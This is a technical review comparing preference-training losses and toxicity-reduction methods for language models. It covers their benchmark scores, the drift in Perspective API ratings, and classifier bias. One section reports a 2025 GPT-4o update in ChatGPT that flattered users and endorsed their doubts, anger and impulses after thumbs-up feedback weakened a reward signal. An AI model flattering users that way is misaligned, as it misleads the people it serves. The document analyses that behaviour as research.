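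Split labels also lack an absolute standard, which is the main advantage of real labels. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores provide one. Jung and colleagues used these scores to prepare data for DPO by pairing the higher-scoring answer to each prompt with the lower-scoring one and dropping ties. For KTO and BCO, they used the same prompts and counted only the top score as a thumbs-up.

Because ties were removed, the two answers in a pair can't both have the top score. Since 39% of the labels were good, about 78% of the pairs contain one good answer and 22% contain none. In that 22%, DPO trains the model to prefer an answer that KTO and BCO train it to avoid. BCO beat DPO on all four models, which suggests that judging answers against an absolute standard is useful. But KTO used the same labels and beat DPO only on the smaller models, so the standard alone wasn't enough to beat DPO on every model.

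These were still careful ratings by annotators, and every prompt had two answers. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark of real binary feedback.

The 2024 version of the paper used data closer to a log of clicks. It took only one model's answers from UltraFeedback, so each prompt had a single answer, and counted the top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. GPT-3.5's answers to open-ended chat prompts had a fair balance of good and bad labels, but its answers to question-answering tasks were mostly labelled bad. A label therefore carried information about the prompt as well as the answer, as it would in a real log.

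Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6B model on these labels, using density-ratio weighting to correct for the mix of prompts. The model beat GPT-3.5's answers 16.16% of the time with the weighting and 13.75% without it. Reaching 16.16% needed eight classifiers to estimate the ratio, and a single classifier gave 14.60%. KTO, which has no such correction, did not improve the small model on two of the three datasets built this way. The experiment shows that confounding by prompt does harm, but it doesn't show how much better pairs would have been, because DPO had none to train on.

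Ma and colleagues compared CoPE, a DPO-based method, with KTO and BCO on writing in one user's style. For each of the user's texts, CoPE samples a rejected answer to the same prompt. The bad examples for KTO and BCO were other people's texts, written for other prompts. On all five tasks, CoPE's output shared more words with the user's real writing than KTO's or BCO's output did. For reviews, its word-overlap score was 0.335, compared with 0.315 for BCO.

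This may be because two answers to the same prompt differ less in subject matter, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn by mistake. But CoPE also changes how the model generates text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. C-BPO, which corrects for outputs wrongly labelled bad, beat CoPE on all five tasks by the same measure without using pairs, so correcting the labels helped more here than having a rival answer.

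### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

The best-known use of real clicks is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

That May, OpenAI said it believed the thumbs signal and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery directly.

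The episode shows that clicks can be consistently biased. Differences in leniency average out over millions of users, but a shared preference for being agreed with does not, so collecting more clicks only teaches the model that preference more precisely.

OpenAI's account gives very little evidence about which loss to use. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, and the account doesn't mention KTO or BCO. OpenAI also published no test in which only the thumbs signal changed, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

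Pairs might not have prevented the problem either. A comparison cancels whatever affects both answers equally, such as an easy prompt or a generous rater, but it doesn't cancel flattery when one answer flatters more than the other. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up would probably also choose it over a blunter one, and DPO would then train the model to flatter.

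## How the detoxification methods compare

Detoxification methods are easier to compare than chat methods because most researchers have used the same model (GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters), the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the same classifier, Perspective API. Liu, Sap and colleagues drew these prompts at random to test DExperts. Later researchers reused the prompts and often copied the old scores, although Perspective API had changed since those scores were measured.

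### The standard results

The table combines scores from Liu, Sap and colleagues with those of Lu, Welleck and colleagues, who added Quark and PPO. GeDi uses a small language model, trained on toxic and non-toxic text, to estimate how likely each candidate token is to keep the text non-toxic. DAPT, or domain-adaptive pretraining, continues GPT-2's ordinary training on about 150,000 web documents, the least toxic 2% of a large collection. PPO maximises the same Perspective score as Quark. The last column gives the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

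| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity (GPT-2's in the same paper) | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 (25.45) | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 (25.45) | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 (25.45) | 0.84 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 (25.45) | 0.80 |
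| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 (25.45) | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 (11.31) | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 (11.31) | 0.80 |

GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, DExperts for 13% and Quark for 3.5%. PPLM had almost no effect. Because it is slow, Liu, Sap and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 prompts, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points on its toxicity probability. Sampling error could therefore mask a small benefit, but it can't explain the 30-point gap between PPLM and GeDi. PPLM can change a model's output, since Lee and colleagues used it to write their toxic continuations, but they steered towards toxicity and used a much larger step size.

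The two papers' perplexities can't be compared directly. Both papers say they measure the perplexity of the continuations under the larger GPT-2 XL, but untreated GPT-2 scores 25.45 in one and 11.31 in the other. Lu, Welleck and colleagues copied the older methods' perplexities unchanged, so Quark looks far more fluent than DExperts in their table (12.47 against 32.41). The teams may have averaged differently. For example, perplexities of 10 and 100 have a mean of 55, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 32.

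It is fairer to compare each method with the GPT-2 perplexity reported in the same paper. On that basis, Quark raises perplexity by 10%, PPO by 26%, DExperts by 27% and GeDi by 136%. Quark still looks the most fluent, but PPO no longer looks more fluent than DExperts.

Human judges saw smaller differences than the classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues had three raters compare each of 960 pairs of continuations. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by ten percentage points, and rated the two equally fluent. They also judged DExperts less toxic than PPLM, DAPT and GeDi more often than the reverse.

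Lu, Welleck and colleagues ran similar comparisons for Quark. Judges rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's 21% of the time and more toxic 7% of the time. The figures were 14% and 10% against DExperts. Quark tied with both PPO and DAPT at 12% each way, although the paper states that people rated Quark less toxic than every baseline.

Quark tied with DAPT even though the classifier found toxic output for ten times as many prompts with DAPT. Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while a judge sees only one. If every prompt were equally likely to lead to toxic text, about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations and 0.14% of Quark's would be toxic, so most comparisons would contain no toxic text. By the same calculation, only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations would be toxic, yet judges preferred Quark to GPT-2 by 14 points, so they must often have been reacting to differences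 too mild for the classifier to count.

Quark also reduced toxicity on WritingPrompts, a set of short-story prompts it had not trained on. Its maximum toxicity was 0.193 and its toxicity probability 0.018, compared with 0.572 and 0.610 for GPT-2. Judges found it less toxic than PPO 15% of the time and more toxic 8% of the time. The ranking of GeDi and DExperts depends on the prompts. On WritingPrompts, GeDi was less toxic (0.261 and 0.050 against 0.343 and 0.156), though its perplexity was 91.

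### Where the DPO result comes from

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO with a maximum toxicity of 0.180 and a toxicity probability of 0.026, which would put it ahead of Quark. These figures come from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *TRACE Back from the Future* (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025), which adapted Lee and colleagues' code to GPT-2 large and tested the result on the standard prompts.

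The TRACE paper doesn't describe DPO's training pairs. They are most likely Lee and colleagues' 24,576 pairs, which use PPLM's text as the rejected output, because the code was written for those pairs. If so, DPO learned from continuations of Wikipedia sentences and still worked on prompts from the wider web. Quark, by contrast, trained on 85,000 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

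DPO's text was also less varied than GPT-2's. Its share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.76, against 0.87 for GPT-2, and the entropy of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, was 24% lower. Perplexity fell from 25.57 to 21.59. These changes would be expected if the model had learned to imitate greedy text, the preferred half of Lee and colleagues' pairs. The multilingual models that Li, Yong and Bach trained on those pairs showed a less consistent pattern.

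Low toxicity doesn't have to cost variety. TRACE, the method that the paper introduces, leaves GPT-2's weights alone and steers it during generation, as DExperts does. However, it also estimates how toxic the rest of the text is likely to become after each candidate token. For this it trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate GPT-2. It also gives every token a weight, so that the product of the weights in a text estimates the probability $p(s)$ that the text is non-toxic. With these two parts, the average over all possible continuations has an exact formula that is cheap to compute, and TRACE samples from

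$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_{\mathrm{HMM}}(s \mid x_{\le t})$$

The basic form of TRACE had practically the same toxicity scores as DPO (0.187 and 0.026), while its share of distinct two-word sequences stayed at 0.87. A sharper version lowered the toxicity scores to 0.163 and 0.016, with 0.85 of two-word sequences distinct.

The TRACE table strikes out the perplexities of Quark, PPO and DPO as probable signs of repetitive text, because they are lower than GPT-2's. The suspicion is reasonable for DPO, but for Quark and PPO it results from mixing the two perplexity scales. The table sets Quark's 12.47 beside a GPT-2 figure of 25.57, although Quark's perplexity was higher than GPT-2's in the paper that measured it. Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeat the mismatch.

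### Rescoring the old outputs

The TRACE table also lists a higher maximum toxicity for PPLM (0.520) than for GPT-2 (0.385), but PPLM did not make the model more toxic. The researchers scored GPT-2 themselves but copied PPLM's score from 2021, when Perspective gave the same kind of text much higher scores.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this drift by rescoring old text with the API. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although they report 49%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, about 5,000 remained there.

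Many of the old scores were wrong. The score for a sentence opening about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores rose for some prompts with swear words run together. The newer version was therefore not just more lenient, and no single factor can convert old scores to new ones.

Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

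Rescoring also changed how the detoxification methods compared. UDDIA, a method from late 2022 that adjusts a model during generation, had a published maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same text scored 23.6% a few months later. Despite this lower score, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods, while DAPT looked better.

*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) gives the new scores for most of the older baselines. Its method uses the DExperts formula but replaces the two fine-tuned models with searches through stored toxic and non-toxic comments. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) provide another check in *DESTEIN*. They rescored the prompts, chose 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic ones, and reran the baselines. Each cell in the table gives maximum toxicity, then toxicity probability.

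| Method | Original scores, 2021–2022 | Later API version, non-toxic prompts | Later API version, half toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 / 0.520 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.557 / 0.567 |
| PPLM | 0.520 / 0.518 | 0.38 / 0.24 | – |
| DAPT | 0.428 / 0.360 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.378 / 0.261 |
| GeDi | 0.363 / 0.217 | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.416 / 0.314 |
| DExperts | 0.314 / 0.128 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.270 / 0.089 |
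| Goodtriever | – | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.314 / 0.171 |
| PPO | 0.218 / 0.044 | – | – |
| Quark | 0.196 / 0.035 | – | – |
| DPO | – | 0.180 / 0.026 | – |
| TRACE | – | 0.163 / 0.016 | – |
| DeStein | – | – | 0.203 / 0.061 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. The DPO and TRACE scores belong in the middle column because the TRACE paper's scores for GPT-2 (0.385 and 0.254) agree with the rescored figures.

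DExperts beats GeDi and DAPT in all three columns, and PPLM scores about the same as untreated GPT-2 in every test that included it. The order of GeDi and DAPT reverses when half the prompts are toxic. DExperts' low toxicity also comes with a larger rise in perplexity on those prompts, from GPT-2's 27 to 74, compared with a 27% increase in the original test. The toxic prompts may be responsible, since they leave DExperts fewer harmless tokens to choose from, but DAPT's perplexity also rose, from 31 to 47.

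On the newer scale, DPO has almost no advantage over DExperts. Its maximum toxicity is slightly lower, and its toxicity probability is about the same. The advantage looks much larger when DPO is compared with the old DExperts scores, which were 0.314 for maximum toxicity and 0.128 for toxicity probability.

Quark's lead over DExperts is probably real, although its results table could mix versions of Perspective too. Lu, Welleck and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but took the older baselines' scores from the DExperts paper. On rescoring, UDDIA's scores dropped by 29%, about as much as GPT-2's (26%) and DExperts' (33%). This suggests that most of the drift came after UDDIA's tests in 2022, so Quark's scores are probably on the old scale.

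If so, Quark may also outperform DPO. If its maximum toxicity fell in the same proportion as GPT-2's, it would be about 0.145, below DPO's 0.180. This is only a rough guess, because scores did not fall uniformly. Rescoring Quark's text would settle it.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 large dates from 2019, and tests on later models rarely include all the competing methods. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada with DExperts, which lowered its maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293 and its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. Goodtriever reduced toxicity in every Pythia and OPT model that Pozzobon and colleagues tried, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

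DeStein has the widest test. It needs pairs, but builds them in the opposite direction from Lee and colleagues, starting with toxic text. GPT-2 generated 10,000 texts without a prompt, Perspective scored their toxicity, and GPT-4 rewrote the 500 most toxic politely while keeping their meaning. Li, Jiang and colleagues then discarded pairs whose two halves differed greatly in likelihood, because such pairs might differ in fluency as well as toxicity. This filter addresses the same problem that PPLM's artefacts create in Lee and colleagues' data. For each attention head (one of the parallel units through which a layer reads earlier text), DeStein averages the difference between the model's activations on the two halves to get a direction. It adds these directions during generation, giving more weight to heads where a simple classifier can tell toxic text from harmless text.

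| Model | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.557 → 0.203 | 0.567 → 0.061 | 27.3 → 37.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | 0.590 → 0.160 | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 0.550 → 0.170 | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.622 → 0.437 | 0.661 → 0.382 | 16.1 → 33.3 |
| MPT 7B | 0.506 → 0.291 | 0.500 → 0.157 | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 0.560 → 0.190 | 17.0 → 20.3 |

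DeStein cut maximum toxicity by 64% in GPT-2 large, the model used in its main experiments, but by only 30% to 45% in the other models. Results on GPT-2 large therefore seem to overstate how well a method will work on other models. On Llama 2 13B, DeStein still did much better than a lightweight version of DAPT, which reached 0.473 and 0.440. DExperts, GeDi, Quark and DPO were not tested on the larger models.

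The TRACE paper tested DPO on Google's Gemma-2B. DPO lowered maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.222 and toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.06, and TRACE lowered them further, to 0.189 and 0.02. DPO again made the text less varied, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.86 to 0.74. GPT-4 still graded DPO's text highest for fluency, at 3.94, compared with 3.76 for the original model and 3.72 for TRACE. Its grades for diversity differed by less than 0.1.

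On this evidence, DPO reduces both toxicity and variety in a newer model too. The evidence for ranking DExperts, Quark and DPO against one another is still limited to GPT-2, and may not support a ranking even there.

### What a low score means

Perspective's scores, which range from 0 to 1, can also overstate the probability that a continuation is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, where a score of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance of toxicity. But if only 3% of a model's continuations are toxic, then by Bayes' rule the same score means a probability of about 3%, and a score of 0.9 means about 22%. Toxicity probability counts every continuation that scores above 0.5, so many of those it counts may be harmless.

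The errors fall unevenly. Hartmann and colleagues list several kinds:

- In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity.
- Replies that oppose hate speech can themselves score as hateful, and so can slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use.
- Hatred that depends on background knowledge often escapes notice.

Pozzobon and colleagues add that automatic toxicity tools tend to give higher scores to writing from minority and "non-normative" communities, so both dialect and subject matter can raise a score. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic.

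These biases matter more once a method trains on the scores. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that changed from toxic to non-toxic on rescoring. A model trained with Quark or PPO on the older scores could have earned a reward by avoiding those words, and the test would have counted this as detoxification. DExperts can learn the same avoidance from its training comments. The tables above would not reveal either problem, because they don't measure how often a model mentions different groups or how well it handles their dialects.

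The methods depend on Perspective to different degrees. Quark and PPO use it as their reward, TRACE fits its token weights to Perspective scores, and DAPT and DeStein use it to select text. DExperts and the DPO pairs of Lee and colleagues rely on human labels, which makes their test results more independent of Perspective. They are not fully independent, because the labels come from datasets that Jigsaw supplied, and Hartmann and colleagues note that such labels usually follow the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data.

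Some outside evidence suggests that the reductions are real. Human judges also rated DExperts and Quark less toxic than GPT-2, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that toxicity scores from a different classifier, Detoxify, fell sharply after DPO. But Quark tied with DAPT among human judges, so it is unclear how much of its lead on Perspective comes from learning to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic.

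Toxicity scores for long texts may also be unreliable. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested continuations of 1,000 tokens and report that their method, an extension of TRACE, lowered toxicity probability from 0.226 to 0.006. GPT-2's own maximum toxicity was slightly lower on these long texts (0.369) than on short ones (0.385), which is odd because a long text has many more chances to contain an insult. Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of an input, according to Hartmann and colleagues, or roughly the first hundred tokens. Unless Yidou-Weng and colleagues split the texts before scoring them, they measured only about the first tenth of each.

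Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers could use these to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, but a classifier trained to match them would inherit Perspective's biases. Anyone who still has access and has kept old continuations, especially Quark's, could rescore them before it closes. After that, a fair comparison will require running every method's text through a new classifier.

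### Matching the method to the labels and the access

DExperts has the best record for someone who has both toxic and harmless comments but can access only a model's next-token probabilities. It has beaten GeDi, the other method here that steers with small trained models, under two versions of the API, but not on story prompts. Goodtriever is a reasonable substitute when speed matters, since it generates text in 43% less time than DExperts, with slightly higher toxicity.

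Either method can work with a moderation log that contains only removed comments, though the output becomes somewhat less fluent. Using only toxic comments, Goodtriever reached toxicity scores of 0.23 and 0.04, nearly as low as with both toxic and non-toxic comments, but its perplexity rose from 27 to 39. Harmless text alone works less well. DAPT trains only on such text, and DExperts' non-toxic expert, used by itself, reached just 0.485 and 0.464 on the old scale.

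Quark suits a developer who can change the model's weights and has a scorer that can rate new outputs throughout training. If the scorer is available only once, for a fixed batch of the model's own outputs, TRACE is a better choice. Preparing its hidden Markov model for GPT-2 large took about 20 hours on one graphics card, but fitting it to a new attribute then takes about ten seconds. TRACE slows generation by about 10%. DeStein suits a developer who has access to the model's activations and a way to rewrite toxic text. It needs no training of the language model and slows generation by 14%.

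DPO suits developers who control the weights, want generation at normal speed and have pairs or can generate them. They should check the variety of the output as well as its toxicity, because DPO reduced variety in both models that the TRACE paper tested. Perspective's closure affects DPO less than it affects Quark, since Lee and colleagues built their DPO pairs from labelled comments and needed the API only for testing, while Quark needs a new reward before it can train.
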